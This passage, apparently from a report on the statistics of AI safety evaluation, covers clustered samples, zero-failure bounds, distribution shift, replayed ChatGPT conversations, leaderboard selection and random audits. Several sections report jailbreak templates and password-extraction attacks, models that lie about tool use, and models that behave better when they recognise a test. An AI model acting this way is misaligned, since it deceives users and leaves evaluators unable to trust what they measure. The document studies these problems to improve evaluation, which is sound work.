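The units drawn at random may differ from the most obvious groups in the data. Qiu divided the 500 problems of a mathematics benchmark into 35 groups by subject and difficulty. The usual 95% intervals contained the true score only 58% of the time when whole groups were drawn at random, but 99% of the time when every sample had the same mix of groups. Subject and difficulty affected the scores in both cases, but with a fixed mix they no longer made the samples differ.

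Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are few clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a study of cultural values in language models, gives about 50 clusters as the standard minimum, below which the standard errors tend to be too small. Qiu tried a related method that repeatedly redraws whole clusters from the sample. Its 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two repositories, and never with one, because a sample from a single repository contains no information about how repositories differ.

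Two remedies use information from outside the sample. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated clustered tests of 3 to 100 questions and found that only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster gave intervals with the right coverage. The comparison favours this model because the simulated data came from the same model and priors. Qiu instead estimated ρ from earlier or separate results and multiplied the width of the usual intervals by the square root of the design effect. On clustered samples, this raised coverage to between 93% and 98% for the average success rate, but to only 76% for pass@16, which scores the best of 16 attempts, with ten templates.

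### A clean test from a few templates

When a test has no failures, all of these standard errors are zero because every score equals the mean, so the interval has zero width. The evaluator needs an upper limit on the failure rate instead. The exact formula behind the rule of three gives a limit of 4.6% for the effective sample size of 64, compared with 0.3% for 1,000 independent prompts.

Kaur calls this substitution a first-order heuristic because the design effect describes the variance of a mean, not the chance of seeing no failures. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own failure rate p, drawn from a beta distribution. The probability that a template produces 50 clean outputs is the average of (1 − p)^50 over that distribution. This average is higher than the value at the average p, so clustering makes a clean test more likely and therefore weaker evidence.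 The formula in *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives a 95% upper limit of about 1.9% when ρ = 0.3. This is below 4.6% because the model includes many templates that fail occasionally, and 50 prompts would probably reveal those. With a correlation of 0.3 between failures, the limit cannot exceed about 4.8% for any distribution of failure rates.

The correction can still flatter the model because the correlation between failures may not be 0.3. An evaluator usually estimates ρ from common results, such as the quality of ordinary answers, and rare failures can depend on the template much more strongly. For example, a template that frames a forbidden request as fiction might get past the model's refusals with any details filled in. If every template fails or passes as a whole, the test contains only 20 draws. When a share s of templates fail, a clean test has probability (1 − s)^20, and the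 95% upper limit on s is

1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 13.9%

This is three times the limit from the effective sample size and 46 times the limit from the rule of three. If 1 template in 100 causes failures, a random choice of 20 misses all such templates 82% of the time, and writing more prompts from those 20 doesn't help. Correlation also weakens quantile estimates. If all prompts from a template have the same risk score, the highest score in the test exceeds only the 86% quantile with 95% confidence, rather than the 99.7% quantile it would exceed if the prompts were independent.

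If a test finds no failures, evaluators cannot use it to estimate how strongly failures are correlated. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* pools three trials in which children received repeated treatments and none had an adverse event related to the trial. Because the data could not show how strongly events in the same child would be correlated, the paper calculates upper limits on the event rate for correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1. For the 20 templates, the same approach gives upper limits on the failure rate of 0.3%, 7.4% and 13.9%. Without separate evidence about the correlation, an evaluator can defend only the 13.9% limit.

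### The extremal index

When outputs have risk scores, extreme value theory can measure how dependence between draws affects the maximum score. Suppose an average of τ draws in a long sequence exceed a high threshold. If the draws are independent, the probability that none exceeds it is about e^(−τ). For many dependent sequences, the probability is about e^(−θτ), where θ is between 0 and 1, and *Inference for the limiting cluster size distribution of extreme values* (2008) uses this relation to define θ as the extremal index. The maximum of n dependent draws then behaves like the maximum of θn independent ones. The expected number of high scores is still τ, but they arrive in clusters with an average size of 1/θ.

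The definition of θ requires the sequence to be stationary, which means that the joint probabilities of its values are the same throughout the sequence. High values far apart must also be nearly independent. A log of model outputs could meet both conditions if users and the model change little over the period, but not if a new attack spreads halfway through. *Extremal clustering in non-stationary random sequences* (2019) discusses the difficulty of even defining θ for sequences that change over time.

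To estimate θ, an analyst sets a high threshold and divides the number of clusters above it by the number of individual values above it. The blocks method cuts the sequence into equal blocks and counts each block with at least one value above the threshold as a cluster. The runs method starts a new cluster whenever at least a set number of lower values separates two values above the threshold. If 40 of the 1,000 test prompts scored above the threshold and they came from only eight templates, treating each template as a block would give θ = 8/40, or 0.2. The highest score would then behave like the highest of 200 independent draws, and would exceed the 98.5% quantile with 95% confidence.

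The estimate depends on the analyst's choices. According to *A new blocks estimator for the extremal index* (Ferreira and Ferreira, 2021), most methods require two parameters, whose values affect how well the methods perform. Berghaus and Bücher (2016) analyse blocks methods that require only one in *Weak convergence of a pseudo maximum likelihood estimator for the extremal index*. Robert, Segers and Ferro (2008) showed in *A Sliding Blocks Estimator for the Extremal Index* that overlapping blocks make better use of the data than separate ones. But θ describes the limit of very high thresholds, and a test of 1,000 outputs has few values above such thresholds. An evaluator has to estimate θ at a lower threshold and assume that clustering is similar at higher ones.

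The extremal index θ can be far from the value one would guess from ρ. In a normally distributed sequence, neighbouring values can be strongly correlated while θ is still 1, if the correlation fades fast enough with distance. Ordinary scores can also be almost uncorrelated while the few extreme ones all come from the same long session.

### Failures that arrive together

Failures in deployment can also share a cause. Users may pass around a successful jailbreak, a developer may introduce an error into the instructions that accompany every prompt, or thousands of agents may read the same malicious web page. For the same average failure rate, shared causes make a day with no failures more likely and increase the number of failures on the worst day.

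The earlier example from Angell and colleagues, with 1,000,000 queries and an average of one failure a day, assumed that failures are independent. The table compares it with a case where failures come in bursts of 100, with one burst every 100 days on average.

| | Independent failures | Bursts of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one failure on a given day | 63% | 1% |
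| Typical number of failures on the worst day of a year | 5 | 100 |

Bursts of failures make the deployment safer on any given day if a single failure would be a catastrophe, but more dangerous if the harm comes from many failures at once, for example because they overwhelm the people who review them. The estimated average failure rate is the same in both cases.

Copies of one model are especially likely to fail together. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the errors of separate agents built on the same model had an average correlation of 0.679, so ten agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The ten agents were all right or all wrong far more often than they would have been if their errors were independent. A market of ten such agents was no more accurate than a single agent working alone (67.6% of questions correct, compared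 with 70.2%).

The same concern applies when many organisations rely on one model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) traces this concern to Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan's work on "algorithmic monoculture", in which institutions that share a model also share its errors. Using several suppliers helps less than it would if their models' errors were independent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance.

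A pre-release test usually gives little information about these bursts. If the evaluator runs all 1,000 prompts in one afternoon, every output comes from the same version of the model, with the same instructions and tools. For any cause of failure that varies from day to day, the whole test counts as only one draw. To learn how much the failure rate varies, the evaluator has to repeat the test on different days and in different configurations, and treat each repetition as a cluster.

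## Samples that do not represent deployment

Users may send a different mix of prompts from the one the evaluator tested. Suppose that long conversations make up 1% of the evaluation distribution in the running example but 10% of the deployment, and that the model fails in 30% of long conversations and never in short ones. Its failure rate is then 0.3% on the evaluator's mix and 3% on the users' mix. The test of 1,000 prompts still has a 5% chance of finding no failures, but the deployment will produce about 30,000 failures instead of 3,000.

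### How far the failure rate can rise

Suppose an evaluator sorts inputs into kinds, narrow enough that the model fails on each kind with the same probability in the test and in use. Let eₖ be the share of kind k in the evaluation distribution, dₖ its share in deployment, and pₖ the probability that the model fails on it. If no kind is more than B times as frequent in deployment as in evaluation, then dₖ ≤ B × eₖ for every kind, and

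deployment failure rate = Σ dₖpₖ ≤ B × Σ eₖpₖ = B × evaluation failure rate

With B = 10, the 0.3% limit from the clean test becomes 3%. The model that fails only in long conversations reaches this limit exactly, because long conversations are ten times as common in deployment as in the test.

The evaluator doesn't need to know which inputs cause failures, but does need a value for B. A test that finds no failures doesn't provide one, so B has to come from counts of real traffic or from an assumption. Counting traffic by broad category can make B look too small. For example, chemistry questions might have the same share in the test and deployment distributions while questions about poisons are 50 times as common in deployment.

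The other guarantees weaken in a similar way. With B = 10, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the highest of 1,000 test scores exceeds the 97% quantile of the deployment scores, down from the 99.7% quantile. On average, up to 9,990 of the 1,000,000 later outputs could exceed every test score, up from 999. The deployment median could lie anywhere between the 5% and 95% quantiles of the evaluation distribution, so an evaluator needs 59 draws instead of six to bracket it with 95% confidence.

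Schwarzer and Niekum give a version that applies only to the tail. If, for every high score, the share of deployment inputs above it is at most ρ times the share of evaluation inputs above it, then the score that one in n deployment inputs exceeds is no higher than the score that one in ρn evaluation inputs exceeds. In the earlier example, one evaluation input in 1,000,000 scores above 6 and one in 10,000,000 scores above 7, so if ρ is 10, Q(1,000,000) in deployment is at most 7. An evaluator can therefore allow for the shift by forecasting for a deployment ten times as large, although the forecast can still be wrong.

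If the evaluation distribution lacks some kind of input altogether, no finite B exists. A test without attached files, for instance, sets no limit on how often the model fails when users attach them. Suppose the missing kinds make up a share s of the deployment. In the worst case the model fails on all of them, so

deployment failure rate ≤ B × evaluation failure rate + s

If 2% of deployment prompts are of kinds that the test lacks, the limit rises from 3% to 5%, and testing more prompts from the same source does not reduce the added 2%. If a few rare kinds of prompt have very high ratios, the evaluator can also count their deployment share in s and use a smaller B for everything else.

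### Reweighting by known frequencies

An evaluator who knows how common each kind is in both distributions can correct the estimate by weighting each result by dₖ/eₖ. In the running example, long conversations get a weight of 10 and short ones a weight of 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. If the test had ten long conversations and the only failure was in one of them, the unweighted failure rate would be 0.1% and the weighted one 1%.

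Unequal weights make the estimate less precise. If the results are independent and each has variance σ², the variance of their weighted mean is σ² × Σwᵢ² / (Σwᵢ)². Comparing this with σ²/n, as for clustered draws, gives

effective sample size = (w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²)

With ten long conversations at weight 10 and 990 short ones at weight 0.91, the 1,000 prompts have an effective sample size of 550. If the sample had only one long conversation, that conversation would need a weight of 100, and the effective sample size would be 92.

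When a test finds no failures, the weighted failure rate is zero whatever the weights are, so the evaluator again needs an upper limit. A limit based on the effective sample size can be far too low, because the formula assumes that results vary equally within every kind of prompt, while failures may occur only in the kind that was undersampled. Ten long conversations without a failure are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 26% in long conversations. If long conversations make up 10% of the deployment, failures at that rate would bring the overall rate to 2.6%. The table shows both limits for tests of 1,000 prompts with no failures.

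| Long conversations in the test | Weight of each | Effective sample size | Limit from effective sample size | Limit if failures can fall anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 10 | 550 | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| 1 | 100 | 92 | 3.2% | 9.5% |
| 0 | undefined | undefined | none | 10.3% |

An evaluator who can still choose the prompts should include enough of every kind that is common in deployment, because reweighting the results cannot make up for kinds of prompts that were never tested.

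### Similar distributions with different tails

Two distributions can be similar overall and still have very different extreme quantiles, so checking overall similarity does not replace having counts for each kind of input. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that, if the deployment is large enough, two common measures of the difference between distributions can be arbitrarily small while the extreme quantiles are arbitrarily far apart. One is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over draws from one distribution, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each draw is under that distribution than under the other. The second is the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

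The proof constructs such a pair of distributions. Evaluation scores follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so one in N exceeds log N. Deployment scores follow the same distribution, except that a fraction 2/N of them is shifted up by log N + D. The score that one input in N exceeds is therefore at least D higher in deployment than in evaluation. With N = 1,000,000 and D = 10, one evaluation input in a million scores above 13.8, and at least one deployment input in a million scores above 23.8. Yet the KL divergence between the two distributions is at most 0.000032, and the Wasserstein distance is at most 0.000048.

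The probability of any event differs by at most two in a million between these distributions, so an average failure rate would hardly change. Overall similarity therefore gives some assurance about averages but none about extreme scores. The ratio B does reflect the difference, because scores above 23.8 are about 44,000 times as frequent in deployment. This makes the bound on the failure rate useless, which is the right result for an evaluator worried about those scores. The proof doesn't show that every forecasting method must fail at a given deployment size, and a sufficiently cautious forecast could still be high enough.

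An evaluator with scored samples from both distributions can compare their quantiles directly, but only as far into the tail as both samples reach. Any claim about how the quantiles differ beyond that point requires an assumption about the tails.

Schwarzer and Niekum also tested the effect of a shift experimentally. They gave a small open model, Qwen3-0.6B, a secret password and an instruction never to reveal it, then tried to extract it with prompts from five families. They used the highest risk scores among 44 evaluation prompts to forecast the highest leak probability among 891 deployment prompts. When both sets came from the same mixture of families, the mean squared error was 3.08. When the evaluation prompts came only from the mildest family and the deployment prompts from the other four, the mean squared error rose to 13.83. They measured errors in powers of ten, so these figures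 correspond to typical errors of about 60-fold and 5,000-fold in the leak probability.

Under the shift, the forecast was too low in 67 of 70 trials. Prompts from the mildest family never had a leak probability above 0.7%, but for 25 of the 40 passwords, some prompts optimised by a search algorithm had one above 50%. The evaluation set contained none of the other families, so no finite B applied.

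Fitting a simple correction to forecasts for other passwords with the same mismatch between the two sets reduced the error to 1.18. This suggests that evaluators can partly correct for a shift if they have scored examples from both distributions. The experiment did not test unanticipated shifts.

### Replaying real conversations

Developers with access to real traffic can try to avoid the shift. The most direct attempt is deployment simulation, in which Williams and colleagues had a new model write the next reply in conversations sampled from an earlier model's traffic. An automated judge then labelled the replies, using fixed instructions for each type of misbehaviour. They used the share of replies with a given label as the forecast of that label's rate after release. Once the model was in use, they applied the same judge to its real conversations and compared the rates.

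The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from the deployment of GPT-5.4 Thinking and about 200,000 from each of three earlier models in the series. The 20 categories of behaviour were 11 types of disallowed or harmful content, such as harassment and support for extremism, and nine types of behaviour related mainly to misalignment, such as inventing a tool's results.

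The team registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered revised forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the measured rates. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000. The 20 published forecasts for GPT-5.4 have about the same median error, but some were much further off, as this selection shows.

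| Behaviour (rates per 100,000 replies) | Rate with the previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Measured after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking, in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web, was 21 times as common as forecast. All five forecasts that were wrong by more than a factor of two were too low. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates for a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release.

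The forecasts also did no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor (p = 0.66). Many rates had barely changed, which makes that assumption hard to improve on. Deployment simulation was more accurate than the assumption in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

Deployment simulation did better than OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Across three releases, Williams and colleagues counted 13 cases in which the rate of some type of disallowed content changed by at least 1.5 times. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of them and Challenging Prompts in seven. All four models had a failure rate of 0.0% on the extremism prompts in that set, even though the rate of disallowed extremism content in real use rose more than fivefold between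 the last two models. The clean result on difficult prompts was not evidence that the behaviour was absent from ordinary traffic, or even that it was becoming rarer.

To separate the sources of error, the team also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Any remaining gap between the simulated and measured rates had to come from the simulation, not from a change in what users asked. This gap accounted for most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. The team suspected that the main cause was a difference between the software it used to generate replies and that of the live product. Replacing the old conversations with new ones, while keeping the model and simulation the same, changed the rates by a factor of at most about 2.5. That figure describes the average effect of new traffic on 20 known behaviours, so individual kinds of input could have become far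 more common without moving any of those averages much.

Outside evaluators can't access OpenAI's traffic, but some conversations are public. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, argue that governments, safety organisations and independent researchers need ways to test models under realistic conditions. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose contributors received free access to ChatGPT and agreed to publication. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. The WildChat replays also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. For common behaviours, old public conversations are a usable substitute, at least for models from the company whose product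 supplied them.

Replaying conversations makes a sample more representative, but the sample can still be too small to show very rare behaviour. OpenAI states that the method, as tested, cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. In the running example, a behaviour at that rate would appear about five times in the deployment of 1,000,000 prompts.

The study's threshold for finding a new type of misbehaviour is higher, at 1 in 35,000 replies. The team assumed that its automated audit would detect any new type with at least ten examples among about 700,000 replies, and allowed for up to ten such types. A type that occurs once in 35,000 replies would produce 20 examples on average and fewer than ten only 0.5% of the time, which keeps the chance of missing any of the ten types below 5%. The audit found no new type in GPT-5.4's real conversations. A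 retrospective check showed that the audit would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, which introduced it, but that behaviour was fairly common.

### What replay misses

A replayed conversation contains the earlier model's replies up to the point where the new model takes over. Suppose the earlier model refused a dangerous request and the user gave up. If the new model complies, replay can reveal its first harmful reply, but not the follow-up questions that the user would then have asked. The new model also has to continue from replies it might never have written. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. The 2.5-fold effect of new traffic includes some of the difference between continuing from another model's replies and continuing from its own, because GPT-5.4's real conversations contained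 its own earlier replies. Neither result covers rare failures that develop over many turns.

Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files, websites and other software that may have changed since the original run. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. The team therefore had a second language model simulate the tools, using about 120,000 runs by coding agents inside OpenAI. When the simulator had only basic information, the simulated runs passed as real in 11.6% of head-to-head comparisons judged by another model. When it had the original run, a copy of the code and records of past tool results, they passed in 49.5%, where 50% would mean that the judge could not tell them apart. Such a comparison is good evidence that typical runs look realistic, but the records may contain nothing similar to an unusual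 action by the new model.

Users' behaviour also changes as they learn what a new model can do, share ways around its refusals and respond to events in the news. For the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models, although changes to the model's standing instructions may explain part of this. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period and later concluded that the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

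The forecast and the later measurement also rely on the same automated judge. If the judge misses some type of harmful reply, both rates can be too low and still agree closely. Replay does reduce a different source of error, since the model mistook replayed conversations for tests about as rarely as it did real ones.

Replaying past conversations cannot test entirely new uses. People may bring a more capable model tasks that they never gave the old one, and a new tool allows requests that were not possible before. Sheahan (2026) argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some failures appear only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use. The sample also left out some existing traffic, such as ChatGPT's temporary chats and the conversations of users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. A forecast from the remaining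 conversations applies to this other traffic only if the model behaves similarly there. Without that assumption, the excluded traffic counts toward s, the share of missing inputs. If it made up 5% of a deployment, no number of replays without a failure could bring the upper limit on the overall failure rate below 5%.

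## Samples chosen by someone with an interest in the result

A developer who wants a low failure rate, or an attacker who wants a failure, may choose a sample for the result it gives. The conclusions we can draw from such a sample depend on who chose it, whether they had already seen the results, and whether anyone could still change the population after learning which sample was chosen.

### The best of many results

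Suppose a developer runs the test of 1,000 prompts on ten versions of a model and publishes only one result, a test with no failures. If every version fails on 0.3% of prompts and the tests are independent, each test has a 5% chance of showing no failures, but the chance that at least one of the ten shows none is 40%. A reader who sees only the published test would calculate the usual upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate and trust it far too much.

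Picking the highest score inflates it in the same way. Suppose n variants of a model are equally good, and the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed. Let Φ(x) be the probability that one score is less than x standard errors above the true value. All n scores are below that point with probability Φ(x)^n. The derivative of this expression is the density of the highest score, so

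expected maximum = ∫ x × n × Φ(x)^(n−1) × φ(x) dx

where φ is the normal density. For two variants the integral is 0.56. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives a polynomial approximation for larger numbers, which yields 1.54 for ten variants and 2.51 for 100. If each score has a standard error of 2 points, the winner of ten equally good variants scores about 3 points too high on average, and the winner of 100 about 5 points too high.

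If the variants differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the same as the measurement error. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of 2.8, and the winner of ten is on average 4.4 points above the variants' mean. Half of that lead is luck, because measurement error contributes half of the variance.

Random guessing shows the effect without any real ability. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, considered researchers who try many prompts on the same questions and report the best accuracy. The usual baseline for two-way questions is 50%, the expected accuracy of one random guesser. A fairer baseline is the expected accuracy of the best of t random guessers. If F(k) is the probability that one guesser gets at most k of n questions right, then

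expected best accuracy = (1/n) × Σ k × [F(k)^t − F(k−1)^t]

With 100 questions, the best of ten random guessers scores 57.5% on average. With 1,000 questions, it would take more than 10,000 guessers to reach that average. Yauney and Mimno tried up to 200 prompts in each of 288 combinations of model, task and number of worked examples. The best prompt beat the usual baseline in 255 combinations, but in 56 of those it did not beat the expected best score of as many random guessers as there were prompts.

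Companies have been able to select results this way on public leaderboards. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking users to vote between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test many variants privately and publish only the score they preferred. The paper identified 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to the release of its Llama 4 models. The private variants' scores are not public, so outsiders cannot calculate how much selection raised the published score.

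Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model to measure the effect of luck alone. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. If those margins are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 10 points, and the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 20 points too high. Several members of the team work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise.

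The inflation is smaller when variants make the same mistakes. If the errors in every pair of scores have correlation ρ, the shared part of the error raises or lowers all the scores together. That part doesn't affect which variant scores highest, so the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated that a lead chosen from 27 correlated variants must clear the same threshold as one chosen from 5 to 19 independent variants, depending on the correlation.

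The inflation depends on the correlation between the variants' overall scores, which can differ greatly from the correlation between their answers to individual questions. In one family of five variants, Yang and Chen found a typical correlation of about 0.90 across all questions but only 0.46 between overall scores. The overall score was the plain average of two benchmarks. The smaller one had 8.6% of the questions but contributed about 91% of the sampling variance, and the variants agreed less on it. By the square-root rule, a correlation of 0.46 would make the inflation 73% of its value for independent variants, while an evaluator who used 0.90 would expect only 32%.

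A leaderboard's top score tends to be too high even if every developer submits a single model, because picking the highest score is itself a selection. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the inflation on 14 benchmarks at between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points, with the largest figure coming from a benchmark with only 50 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the top two of 173 entries tied at 79.2%, an estimated 0.9 points too high. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times during 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. These estimates cover only the luck of which tasks a benchmark contains, so any private selection before submission would add to the inflation.

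### Counting the attempts or testing again

If the developer in the running example discloses that the clean result came from one of ten tests, a reader can correct for the selection. Dividing the 5% error probability among the ten tests leaves 0.5% for each, which raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.3% to 0.53%. This Bonferroni correction works even if the tests are correlated. If all ten tests were of the same model, it would be better to count the failures among all 10,000 outputs.

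Readers often don't know the number of attempts, so Yang and Chen calculate how many hidden variants would make a published lead statistically insignificant, for each assumed correlation between variants. But 391 of 394 leads between neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard were not significant even assuming no selection.

Xu and colleagues correct the winning model's score when the results of all the competing models are available. They repeatedly draw a random 268 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, rank the models on those tasks, and compare the winner's score on them with its score on all 500. The average difference, scaled down to allow for the smaller sets, estimates the inflation in the winner's original score. To check the method, they ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored the winners on the other half. The winners' scores on the first half were 2.38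 points too high on average across the 14 benchmarks, and the correction reduced the average error to 0.73 points.

Testing the winner again on fresh questions is simpler and doesn't require knowing how many attempts were made. Luck in the original test doesn't carry over, so the new score is unbiased for questions of that type. In the earlier example, the winner of ten equally good variants should score about 3 points lower on the retest, even though the model hasn't changed.

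Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, measured a similar gap after using automated tools to find good prompts for 11 open-weight models. The best prompt's score on the questions used to choose it was, on average, 1.0 to 3.1 points higher than a reference score based on held-out questions. Part of the gap arises because the reference score is for a rule that spreads its choice over several prompts instead of always taking the top one.

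Fresh questions become less fresh each time developers learn a score on them, because they can keep the changes that raised it. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) notes that by 2024 the organisers of the ARC Prize, a competition in abstract reasoning, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. The organisers acknowledged a risk of overfitting, although competitors had never seen the tasks. Singh and colleagues recommend that leaderboards permanently publish every score, including those of private variants. This would show how many attempts were made on the leaderboard, but not how many were made elsewhere.

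### Failures found by searching

Some users look for failures instead of sending ordinary prompts. The chat model from the first section complies with a forbidden request on only one prompt in 100 million, but an attacker whose method produces such prompts a million times as often as ordinary users do would succeed about once in 100 attempts. The ratio B from the previous section is then 1 million, and multiplying even a very low failure rate by B can give an upper limit above 100%, which is uninformative.

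Attackers can also learn from each attempt, keeping the prompts that came closest to working and changing them slightly. In Schwarzer and Niekum's password experiment, prompts optimised this way could be far more effective than those from the mildest family. A failure rate measured on random prompts is therefore not an upper limit on the rate an attacker can reach by searching. An evaluator has to test a model with attacks to learn how well it resists them, and the result applies only to attackers with similar skill, access and effort.

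Samples chosen to expose failures can also mislead about how often a model fails. If specialists write 1,000 attacks and 40 succeed, the 4% success rate describes that team's attacks, and the failure rate in ordinary use could be far higher or lower. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes claims that a model can do something from claims about how often it does. One genuine failure shows that a model can fail under the test conditions. A claim about how often it fails in deployment also needs evidence about how often those conditions occur there.

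Failures that users post online have the same limitation. If ten different failures appear online after a deployment of 1,000,000 prompts, and all are genuine, the failure rate in that deployment was at least 1 in 100,000. It could have been much higher, because most failures may have gone unnoticed or unreported. Even this minimum can't be calculated from the posts without knowing the total number of prompts.

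A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. If attacks brought out failures at least as often as ordinary prompts do, the failure rate under attack would be an upper limit on the ordinary rate. An evaluator can't assume they do, as the clean results on OpenAI's difficult extremism prompts showed.

### Models that recognise a test

The sampled model can cause the bias if it behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test. This can happen without any intention, because training could have linked features common in tests to more cautious answers. A developer can create a similar difference by tuning a model to a known benchmark or submitting a different version from the one it releases. Singh and colleagues point out that a model on Chatbot Arena was not guaranteed to be the version available to customers.

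The evaluator samples outputs from tests the model can recognise, but the claim is about outputs in ordinary use. Suppose a model recognises 90% of the 1,000 test prompts and never fails on those, but behaves on the other 10% as it would in deployment. Only about 100 prompts are then informative, so the upper limit on the failure rate after a test with no failures rises from 0.3% to about 3%. If the model recognises every test prompt, the upper limit stays at 100% however many more prompts of the same kind are tested. The evaluator usually doesn't know what share of the prompts the model recognises.

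Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that evaluators cannot tell from an average score whether a model behaves differently in tests and in deployment. One model might show a behaviour in every test-like setting and in no deployment-like one, while another shows it half the time in both. On an equal mix of the two settings, both models average 50%. To find the difference, an evaluator has to measure behaviour in each setting separately. In another hypothetical example, a model misbehaves in 5% of tests, and its developer claims a rate of at most 10% in deployment. If other evidence suggests that test conditions lower the rate by 20 percentage points, the deployment rate would be 25%.

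Several groups have measured whether models can tell evaluations from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 records, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked which were tests. Each model's score was the probability that it rated a random evaluation record as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest closed model from each of three companies scored highest among that company's models.

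These scores measure an ability that models show when asked. They don't show that a model considers unprompted whether it is being tested, or that it acts on the answer. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research as evidence that recognising a test can affect behaviour. In the models and tasks studied, covert misbehaviour became more common when the experimenters suppressed a model's reasoning about whether it was in a test, and less common when they introduced such reasoning.

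Developers can also count how often a model mentions being tested. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the rate of such remarks in safety evaluations with the rate in deployment traffic. The two were similar except in a jailbreak evaluation. A higher rate in the evaluation suggests that the prompts look artificial, but similar rates don't rule out that the model recognised the test without mentioning it. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by Anthropic that found internal signs that a model thought it was being tested on about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems, compared with under 1% of real conversations.

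More realistic tests, such as the replayed conversations in deployment simulation, make it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested, but realism helps less when the behaviour is rare and serious. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that many of the risks the institute tests for occur only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform in real use. A model could therefore reasonably suspect a test from the task alone, however realistic the rest of the test is.

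### What a secret random draw restores

An evaluator can get a reliable guarantee from records that an interested party has prepared. The records have to be fixed before anyone but the evaluator knows which ones will be checked, and the evaluator has to choose those at random.

Suppose a developer hands over a fixed list of 100,000 records of a model's outputs, and the evaluator secretly draws 3,000 of them, or 3%, at random. If 100 of the records are bad, each has a 97% chance of being left out of the sample. The chance that all 100 are left out is about 0.97^100, or 5%, so the audit has about a 95% chance of including at least one. The developer can't reduce that chance by placing the bad records at the end of the list or spreading them evenly, because every set of 3,000 records is equally likely to be drawn.

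| Bad records among 100,000 | Chance that a 3% audit includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 23 | 50% |
| 100 | 95% |
| 200 | 99.8% |

If the audit finds nothing, the evaluator can be 95% confident that at most 98 of the 100,000 records are bad. Unlike the limits for prompts written from templates, this limit holds even if all the bad records came from a single burst. Correlation between records doesn't affect it, because the list is fixed and the evaluator draws individual records from it instead of whole groups.

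The draw gives little protection against a single catastrophic record, because it misses that record 97% of the time. If every record had a risk score, the audit would likewise have a 3% chance of including the highest-scoring one, consistent with the earlier m/(m + n) result.

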